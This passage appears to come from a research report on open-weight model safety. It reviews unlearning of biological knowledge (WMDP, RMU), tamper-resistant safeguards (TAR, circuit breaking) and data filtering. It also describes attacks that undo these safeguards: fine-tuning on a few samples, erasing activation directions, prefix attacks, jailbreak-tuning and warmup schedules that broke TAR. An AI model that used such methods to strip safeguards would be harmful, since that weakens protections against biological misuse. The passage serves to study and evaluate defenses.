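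Open models are therefore easier for outsiders to measure, mainly because they answer the questions rather than because their weights are public. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the older Claude Sonnet 4 also answered through ordinary access. For the models that refused, a developer could provide a version without refusals and not release the weights, as OpenAI did internally when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

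### What happened in the laboratory

A novice who scores well on computer-based tests may still be unable to do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on performance in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory work. One group could use closed models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

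This trial had the control group that the MIT hackathon lacked, and it found no sign that the models helped on that measure. But those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The result also doesn't contradict *ABC-Bench*, where the agents' work was largely writing code, because someone can get excellent written advice and still fail at the lab work.

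Hong's team didn't need model weights, because the trial measured what people did with the models they were given. A similar trial of an altered open model would help settle the question that the MIT hackathon left unresolved. That trial would need a model without safeguards, which outsiders can make from open weights without asking permission, or which a willing developer could supply.

### What outsiders can learn only from the weights

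Outsiders need a model's weights to find out what it could do for an attacker who is free to choose the data and methods for retraining it. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss used a web browser, a reward for harmful compliance and the company's own reinforcement-learning software. A commercial fine-tuning service that screens uploads and fixes the training method would not allow such an attack. A developer could run one on an outsider's behalf, but the developer would then decide which attacks took place.

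What retraining could make a model do matters less for a closed model, because attackers, like outside researchers, can't freely retrain it unless someone steals the weights. Much of this red-teaming is necessary because developers release weights, so withholding a model would remove part of the need for the research along with the means of doing it. The argument for giving researchers access is stronger for models that are already public, since attackers have them whether or not researchers study them.

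Developers of open models seldom do enough of this testing themselves. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four evaluation practices to cover risks that methods designed for closed models miss. It reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and finds that one family met all four and most met none.

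That leaves a great deal for outsiders to test. Open weights let them start without permission and check each other's results on an identical model, but only after the model has been released. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on gpt-oss while it could still have decided not to release the model. An outsider who finds the same kind of danger in downloaded weights can only warn people and influence the next release.

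## Can dangerous biological knowledge be unlearned from a trained model?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who strips out the refusals can get at it. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. If it worked, a developer could publish a model's weights with little for an attacker to recover. Researchers have tested unlearning on open models since 2024 and have mostly found that the knowledge was still there.

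### A public test of harmless knowledge

Researchers need a shared test to compare unlearning methods. In early 2024 most tests for dangerous biology were private, and a detailed public one could have helped attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this risk by testing for proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are a precursor, neighbor or component of something dangerous. Its 3,668 four-choice questions cover biology (1,273, known as WMDP-Bio), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

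Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. For biology, they outlined the stages of an attack, from choosing an agent to designing, building and testing it. They then chose topics for these stages, such as the history of biological weapons and the reconstruction of viruses. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality.

Li and colleagues removed hazardous material from the benchmark in a separate step. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls. The researchers removed 122 biology questions for containing sensitive information but kept them as a private test set.

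They also collected two sets of text for unlearning. The forget set for biology contains the scientific papers that the question writers had used, and the retain set contains other biology papers, which the researchers screened by keyword to exclude dangerous topics. An unlearning method uses the papers but not the questions, because the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge rather than 1,273 particular answers.

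### How RMU works

The same paper introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It scrambles the model's internal activations when the text is about a dangerous topic and leaves them alone otherwise. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the trained model for comparison.
2. Choose a fairly early layer (the seventh in the smallest model) and draw a random direction, u, which stays fixed from then on.
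3. Feed the model some forget text, and measure how far its activations at that layer are from a chosen point along u.
4. Feed it some retain text, and measure how far its activations have drifted from those of the frozen copy.
5. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it so that both distances shrink, and repeat a few hundred times.

The two distances are the two parts of the loss:

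L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Here M(t) stands for the activations at the chosen layer for token t, c sets how far along u the target point lies, and α is the weight on the retain term.

The forget term pushes the model's activations for every dangerous passage towards the same meaningless point. That point lies far out, so the activations become very large, and later layers can't process them properly. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards what a novice's knowledge might look like, but Li and colleagues noticed that unlearning depended on the size of the activations and hardly on their direction, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one. The retain term keeps the damage from spreading to the model's other knowledge. For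 retain text, the researchers ended up using Wikipedia articles instead of their biology papers, because text too similar to the forget set partly retaught what they were trying to remove.

They tried RMU on three open-weight models from other developers. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after unlearning on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU's general exam questions. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

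| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU did better than three older unlearning methods that the researchers ran on Zephyr-7B. Each of those methods either left the WMDP-Bio score above 43% or damaged general ability much more than RMU did, and most did both. Zephyr-7B also scored about the same on the 122 withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This suggests that unlearning the proxy knowledge also affected the more dangerous kind, although it is a single check on a small model and WMDP has other weaknesses as a measure.

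Unlearning lowered overall MMLU scores only slightly, but it lowered scores on the virology questions much more. Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on those questions and Yi-34B from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing. This loss would make the models less useful to virologists. Li and colleagues suggested that developers could offer the unlearned model to the public and give approved researchers the original.

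### What the developers of RMU claimed

Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge could be recovered. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, which did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of text to the prompt. GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing.

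They called RMU robust on this evidence, but that conclusion was generous because the GCG test used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. They also acknowledged that RMU, because it changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they applied RMU to another open model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned that model on the cybersecurity forget set, the lost performance came back.

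RMU's developers didn't regard relearning as a failure of the method, because they had designed it mainly for closed models. A company that runs its own model can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers, just before serving the model. The developers said plainly that RMU did not deal with relearning in open-weight models.

### Undoing it with ten pieces of text

Li and colleagues had released the unlearned Zephyr-7B, so anyone could attack the exact model behind their claims. Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), at ETH Zurich and Princeton, attacked it in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. For comparison, they trained two more versions of Zephyr-7B. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes correct answers to dangerous questions less likely. The other used ordinary refusal training on the same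 topics.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio under each attack. The untouched model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Erasing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding a computed prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a few critical weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

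Fine-tuning on ten samples restored nearly all of the "removed" knowledge and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. The samples came from the retain set, which excludes the dangerous material by design.

The prefix attack was a modified version of GCG. RMU had seemed to withstand GCG, but that failure was specific to the original form of the attack. Łucki and colleagues reasoned that RMU starts adding noise as soon as the model detects a dangerous topic, and that the noise then persists. They therefore put the computed text before the question instead of after it, to keep the model from detecting the topic. They optimized the prefix on only six questions.

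RMU did worse than plain refusal training under all four attacks. It did better when the researchers tried to read answers from the model's middle layers, which fits the original probing results. NPO resisted attack best of the methods in the table, though an attacker could still recover a good deal of knowledge from a model trained with it.

### Why this points to hiding

A model can't relearn virology from ten passages about something else. If its accuracy on dangerous questions doubles after training on them, the answers must have been in the weights all along, and the training must have restored access to them. Erasing directions in the model's activations gives even clearer evidence that the knowledge remained, because this attack leaves the weights unchanged and so can't teach the model anything.

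This is unsurprising given RMU's design. It edits only three layers, so whatever the other layers store about virology remains. The later layers fail because they receive noise, and they work again once an attacker removes it. Refusal training has a similar weakness, which Arditi and colleagues had exploited a few months earlier by erasing the refusal direction.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned the distinction into a definition. Suppose that a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the final weights should look no different, on average, from the weights that would have resulted if the other year had been right. In symbols:

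I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If it is zero, no method can recover the answer from the weights.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so retraining on some of them shouldn't teach the model the others. If the model scores above chance on the held-out facts, that knowledge probably remained in the weights after unlearning. They also used a trimmed version of WMDP because several of the original questions rely on the same piece of information.

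The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy in every case. This result covers only settings that kept the model's other abilities nearly intact. Harsher unlearning might remove more knowledge but also do more damage to those abilities.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then applied unlearning to them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on knowledge added by fine-tuning than on knowledge from pretraining. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts because they are clean and harmless, so these tests may overstate how well the methods work.

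A test like this can show that knowledge remains in the model. A failed attack doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because a better attack might succeed, as happened with GCG.

### Distillation and other attempts since

The most promising idea since then is to train new weights instead of repairing the old ones. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an idealized case, training a model with unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen that information. This should be as good as unlearning by example can get, but a few steps of fine-tuning undid the unlearning.

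They then trained a student model, starting from random weights, to imitate an unlearned model. The student learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. A model that starts with dangerous knowledge can learn to behave as if it had none while the knowledge remains in its weights. The student starts without that knowledge and doesn't acquire it from the teacher's answers, which don't contain it.

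Training a large student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO. The developer applies unlearning to a model, damages a copy's weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned original. The noise is meant to destroy knowledge that unlearning only hid, while leaving enough intact that the copy doesn't have to relearn everything. They report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP. Developers already distill many of their models, so for them this could mean adding an unlearning step to that process.

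Other researchers have kept the original weights and tried to make the unlearning harder to reverse. Three results from 2026 stand out:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the minor components of a model's activations, the directions in which they vary least. In one test, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 22.8% after unlearning and only 26.4% after an attempt at relearning, which is close to guessing.
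- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a protective step to NPO. After fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set, Zephyr-7B got 36% of WMDP-Bio questions right with the extra step and 63% without it.
- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further stage of training after RMU. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, less of the knowledge returned under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and the model became better at learning an unrelated task.

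These defenses improve on RMU, which ten samples were enough to undo. But their designers also chose the attacks, and 60 samples is not many for an attacker who has the weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP-Bio questions at many learning rates (the size of each training step). None of the methods prevented relearning once the search covered enough rates. A defense that survives fine-tuning at one learning rate may therefore fail at another that an attacker could find in an afternoon.

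That attack differed from the one by Łucki and colleagues. It trained the model on 1,020 biology questions and tested it on 255 others from the same benchmark, WMDP, whose questions overlap. The model's accuracy before unlearning was about 51%, and training continued until accuracy passed 60% or the model's general language ability deteriorated badly. A model that ends up above its original score has learned something new. So the experiment shows that unlearning doesn't stop an attacker from teaching the model, but it isn't clear evidence that the old knowledge was still there.

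Even if dangerous knowledge were perfectly erased, an attacker who has the right papers could restore it by training the model on them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Erasure would still help, because the attacker would have to find the dangerous material and pay for the training, instead of reviving the knowledge with ten harmless passages. Casper and colleagues also note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is a reason to filter it out before pretraining, as the *Deep Ignorance* project did.

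### What the open weights contributed

Within about seven months of Li and colleagues' WMDP paper, two outside groups showed that its main method left most of the knowledge in the weights. One of the groups, Łucki and colleagues, used the same model that Li and colleagues had tested, so a different setup could not explain the difference in results. A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still calls Łucki and colleagues' work the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of such methods.

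Li and colleagues had reported some of the weaknesses themselves, but the outside researchers refuted the claim that RMU withstood attacks that don't retrain the model. They also showed that a model can relearn the knowledge without much dangerous text. Their work set a standard for later research, and the papers on the 2026 defenses all report relearning tests.

None of these experiments required a frontier model, and most used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that had been public for months or years. The models did need real knowledge from pretraining, given Deeb and Roger's findings on invented facts.

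### Checking a closed developer's claim

A low score on WMDP questions, the first test an outsider would try, is weak evidence that a company has erased dangerous virology from a closed model, because refusal training or a prompt filter can also produce a low score. Some methods called unlearning don't even change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a family of methods that intervene only while the model runs, and warns that these may suppress answers while leaving the underlying representation intact.

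Prompting can sometimes show that a model still has knowledge a company claims to have removed. *REBEL* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that recovered many supposedly unlearned answers on a sample of WMDP-Bio questions, using only prompts and replies. The search worked far better against some unlearning methods than others. A successful search refutes the company's claim, but the knowledge may still be there even if the search fails.

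A fine-tuning service would allow a better test. The company running it would probably block uploads of WMDP questions, but it would have no reason to block ten passages of ordinary biology, which were enough to undo RMU. However, the company also controls what happens after the customer's fine-tuning. It could apply unlearning again, as Li and colleagues recommended, and the outsider would then be testing the second round of unlearning without knowing it. The company could also add a filter to the fine-tuned model.

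To repeat the strongest tests, an outsider would need de facto white-box access, which means being able to run any procedure on the model without receiving a copy of its weights. The company would have to refrain from adding safeguards after the fine-tuning and confirm that the tested model was the one it serves to customers.

Hiding the knowledge may be enough as long as the company keeps the weights private. But if someone steals the weights or the company later releases them, it matters a great deal whether the knowledge was erased or only hidden.

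## Can safeguards survive changes to the weights?

RMU's developers had not designed it to withstand retraining, and training the model on ten passages of ordinary biology undid it. Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that do withstand retraining, but this property, called tamper resistance, has proved hard to achieve and almost as hard to measure.

### Steps, tokens and the choice of attack

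In a typical test, researchers fine-tune the safeguarded model on harmful material and count the steps until the unwanted knowledge or behavior comes back. Each step updates the weights once using a batch of examples, so the amount of training in a step depends on the batch size. A run of 1,000 steps covers 64,000 examples with batches of 64, but only 32,000 with batches of 32. Counting tokens avoids this problem. Casper and colleagues also list computing power and effort among the measures in use, and this variety makes papers hard to compare.

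Both counts depend on the learning rate, the η in the formula for a training step. At a very low rate, thousands of steps hardly change the model. At a very high rate, a few steps can ruin it, and an automatic grader can still rate the ruined model as dangerous. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned some attacks purely to produce harmful answers. One of these attacks cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to any request without being able to help much. For their main results, the researchers therefore counted only attacks that lowered this score by no more than a tenth.

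Defenders also have to preserve the model's abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting all the weights with noise would make a model perfectly tamper-resistant but useless.

Test results also depend heavily on who chooses the attack. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to rating safes. A TL-15-rated safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers know not to expect more. Papers on AI safeguards often make broader claims after testing a few attacks that the defenders picked. According to Casper and colleagues, such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other people attack them, the best safeguards last several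 hundred steps.

### TAR rehearses the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which attacks the model again and again during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacks fail. For biological knowledge, it works roughly like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard. This one works much like RMU.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
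3. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts the next token of dangerous text. Ideally, it would find every token equally likely.
4. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it less confident, and apply that change to the original weights.
5. At the same time, adjust the original weights to preserve the model's predictions and activations on harmless text.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

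As a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is unsure about dangerous text, and L_retain is low when the model has kept its other abilities. The two λs set the balance between these aims. Step 4 is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack.

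The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, it learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead eventually held off the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

The researchers then attacked protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% after the attacks. With RMU, the score rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9%. These averages understate what a real attacker could achieve by trying several attacks and keeping the best result. TAR was weaker against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and takes little compute.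 TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated exam subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

### Circuit breaking reroutes harmful thoughts

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in 2024, mainly as a defense against jailbreaks. Its training shows the model harmful text and pushes the resulting activations until they are perpendicular to the ones the original model would have computed:

cos(h_new, h_old) ≈ 0

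Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. A second part of the training keeps activations on harmless text where they were. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, its activations should turn away from their old direction and the answer should become incoherent.

Circuit-breaker training includes no simulated fine-tuning, so it doesn't prepare the model for changes to its weights. Tamirisa and colleagues tested a circuit-broken version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against five fine-tuning attacks. After the attacks, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% for a model trained with a version of TAR that protects refusals.

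### Running the same attack five times

Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, downloaded the TAR model for biology and a model protected by RepNoise, a related defense that turns activations on harmful questions into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Qi and colleagues reran the developers' attacks using the developers' code. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, numbers that determine things like the order of the examples.

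At two of the learning rates, the most harmful RepNoise run was almost as harmful as the unprotected model. For TAR, the researchers repeated three attacks. In the original paper, two had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. The best of five new runs of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score before TAR. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers hadn't misreported anything, but had seen some of the attacker's less successful runs.

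A little probability shows why this matters. If one run of an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five tries and an 89% chance in ten.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why some runs against TAR failed. The gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the researchers suspected that the resulting updates broke the model. This resembles the early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, instead of 30, and lowered it gradually afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently. With these settings, even training on harmless biology papers from TAR's retain set largely restored the score.

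TAR had also damaged the model more than its developers' tests had shown. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and MMLU fell from 65.7% to 55.0%. The model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions about biology, such as "What is microbiology?" It also became more likely to answer harmful requests on other subjects, and on one test the share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

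These results come from the second version of the TAR model. The first version produced nonsense less often, but it scored above 45% on WMDP-Bio without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in the normal chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers had found that the data meant to preserve harmless abilities accidentally included biology texts, which they removed for the second version.

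An earlier version of the TAR paper, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and its acknowledgments include five of the people behind the re-evaluation, for useful discussions. This correction depended on public models and code. If a company had announced the same result for a closed model, outsiders could not have repeated its attack.

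### Sixteen steps are usually enough

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight points in its training. Adding a public TAR model brought the total to 65. They tried 11 attacks on each model, five that used only prompts and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 16 steps and used at most 128 examples.

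The table shows results for three of the methods, each in its best version. The first three columns of numbers are WMDP-Bio scores, and the last gives scores on a conversation test of whether the model can still write sensibly.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
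| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking performed best overall before tampering. It removed most of the measured knowledge and did little damage to the model. The most effective prompt attack recovered only two points, while tampering recovered 40. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

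TAR was the only method that held up, but the model could barely hold a conversation. Qi and colleagues scored the official TAR model at 5.3 on a similar test, so the damage may depend on the version. They also broke TAR, but this doesn't contradict the table because they fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, while Che and colleagues stopped at 16.

### The 2026 benchmarks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's abilities largely intact. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

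The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples with a jailbreak built into the prompts. TAR again helped a little, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from about 45% to 18%.

The researchers also applied seven published defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The most encouraging result came from a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to data that was only 2% harmful. A defense called Booster, with carefully tuned settings, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the base version of Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41 with Booster. Against the strong version of the attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

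*TamperBench* used these tests to study refusals, so the results don't show how well the newer unlearning methods of 2026 keep knowledge out. The grader also doesn't check whether a convincing answer about biology is correct. The longest reported resistance to restoring knowledge comes from filtering the pretraining data, which held up for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

Two other projects try to improve the test. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout its fine-tuning, instead of only before and after, and summarizes the results in one number, the tamper resistance integral. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning is too narrow a test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with less effort and no training. The evidence is mixed. Erasing the refusal direction works very well, but the one activation attack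 in *TamperBench* had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Would anyone need this research if nobody released weights?

Much biosecurity red-teaming is necessary because developers release weights, and someone who wants weights withheld can say the same of research on tamper resistance. If developers stopped releasing weights, far fewer people could tamper with models, and there would be less need for research on how to stop them. By this argument, counting that research as a benefit of open weights is circular, because open weights create much of the need for it.

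Tamper resistance could also matter for closed models, because their weights can be stolen. A thief, like anyone who downloads an open model, would face only the safeguards in the weights. Che and colleagues mention leaked models as one reason to study tampering. But anyone who can steal a frontier model from a major company is probably skilled and well funded, and having to fine-tune it for several hundred steps wouldn't delay them much. Tamper resistance would help more if the thief then posted the weights online, where less capable people could get them.

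Companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. Hossain and colleagues note that defenses built in before fine-tuning, such as TAR, can protect both open models and closed ones offered through a service. A company that inspects uploads may not need a very strong defense. It mostly has to worry about customers who are careless or who hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, and Booster has worked against data mixed in this way.

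A third reply is that nobody can recall the weights already in circulation, so a world without releases is no longer possible. This is a good reason to study what attackers can do with existing models, but a weaker reason to develop new defenses, because a developer can't add TAR to copies people have already downloaded. New defenses can protect only future releases, and the two sides disagree about whether those should happen. The defenses would still be valuable if some developers kept releasing capable models regardless of what others decided.

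Tampering can reveal what a closed model is capable of, and of the replies, this one depends least on open releases. Testers can't establish that a capability is missing with prompts alone, since nobody can try them all, and fine-tuning is a more demanding test. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. So if fine-tuning brings out very little, prompts probably will too.

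This is only a rule of thumb, since all 65 models descend from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Using it also doesn't require a company to release anything, since de facto white-box access would be enough. But the researchers needed models on which they could try every attack, and they published 64 of them so that others could check and extend the work.

### A higher price for the attacker

No known safeguard makes retraining impossible, so tamper resistance can only make it more expensive. The attacker's bill has roughly these parts:

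cost = (runs × steps per run × price per step) + data + skilled labor

Most papers report only the number of training steps. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Several failed runs could raise the total to a few hundred dollars, which would deter few people planning a biological attack.

Even a perfect safeguard can't make an attacker spend more than it would cost to train a comparable model without safeguards. For this reason, Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what the original model cost to train. The cost of training a comparable model falls as computing gets cheaper. If it falls by a factor of 1.4 every year, a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to break in three years would have to cost about $27,000 to break today. If better training methods raised the yearly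 factor to 4, it would have to cost $640,000.

Skilled labor has probably been a larger obstacle for attackers than computing power. Reliably breaking TAR required people who could read a graph of the gradients and guess that a slower start would help. AI agents that can write and run training code make that skill easier to get. Much of the work is also routine, such as repeating an attack with five seeds, and *TamperBench* can run its attacks and search their settings from a single script. It is meant for defenders, but an agent could run the same kind of search for an attacker. A safeguard that holds only until someone finds the right settings will therefore lose much of its value as agents improve.

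Agents may help less with obtaining data, which matters mainly when the dangerous knowledge is missing from the model rather than just hidden. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding the data would be.

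## Why do data-filtering experiments need a fully open training stack?

Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than hide what it has already learned. Researchers can't apply it to a finished model, so they have to train their own models to study it.

### The same model, trained twice

The basic experiment is to train a model on a collection of documents, train it again without the suspect ones, and compare the results:

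effect of filtering = score(trained on D) − score(trained on D without S)

Researchers train one model on the whole collection of documents, D, and another on D without the suspect documents, S. Everything else stays the same, including the architecture, the training code and the number of tokens. If the filtered model scores lower on virology than the unfiltered one, the missing documents are the likely reason. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, a low score could equally mean that the model is small or poorly trained.

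Meta's Llama models can't support a data-filtering experiment, although anyone can download their weights. Meta did not release the training documents, so outsiders can't remove a chosen subset of them, and it did not release everything else needed to repeat the training. Comparing Llama with another company's filtered model would show little about the effect of filtering, because the two models would differ in many other ways. Training Llama further wouldn't help either, because it has already learned virology, and trying to remove that knowledge would test unlearning instead of filtering.

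*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models that the research group EleutherAI built for experiments on training. The models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained them all on the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. It also published the training code, 154 checkpoints of each model, and a tool that reconstructs exactly which text a model saw at each step.

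Eight of the suite's models were trained on the ordinary Pile and eight on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Comparing the two sets showed no clear benefit from removing the duplicates. In another experiment, the researchers went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with mostly feminine pronouns, which lowered gender bias on a targeted test. Restarting from a late checkpoint is much cheaper than training from scratch, but it doesn't work well for virology because the model has already been trained on most of the documents that the researcher wants to withhold.

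### A keyword list and a classifier

For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the full experiment on biology. They used the design of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model and EleutherAI's public training software, but none of Pythia's weights. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from public web pages, and the last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included many scientific papers and examples of instructions with answers.

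The filter had two stages:

1. **Keyword list.** Llama 3.3 70B picked technical terms out of about 15,000 papers from the WMDP forget set. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were especially common in those papers. A document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, read whatever the list had flagged. If it put the chance that a document contained proxy knowledge above roughly 1%, the document was out.

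The keyword list caught 98% of the proxy documents in a test, but more than half of the documents it flagged in the harder of two test sets were harmless. The harmless share must be higher on the open web, where proxy documents are much rarer. The list flagged 8.42% of the web pages. That figure fell to 0.94% with a classifier that removed only pages it scored as more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge.

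Filtering took little computing power because the keyword search needed almost none and left fewer than a tenth of the documents for the classifier to check. Even when the researchers ran both stages on all the text, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

They trained models with several combinations of the two stages and focused on two. Their "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more terms from the keyword list. Their "weak" filter did the same for the web pages but used the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. Filtering left fewer documents, so they repeated a little text when training the filtered models to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

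### What the filtered models still knew

WMDP-Bio, the usual test of proxy knowledge, partly measures skill at guessing. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. Three language models also got nearly a third of the questions right when shown only the answer choices.

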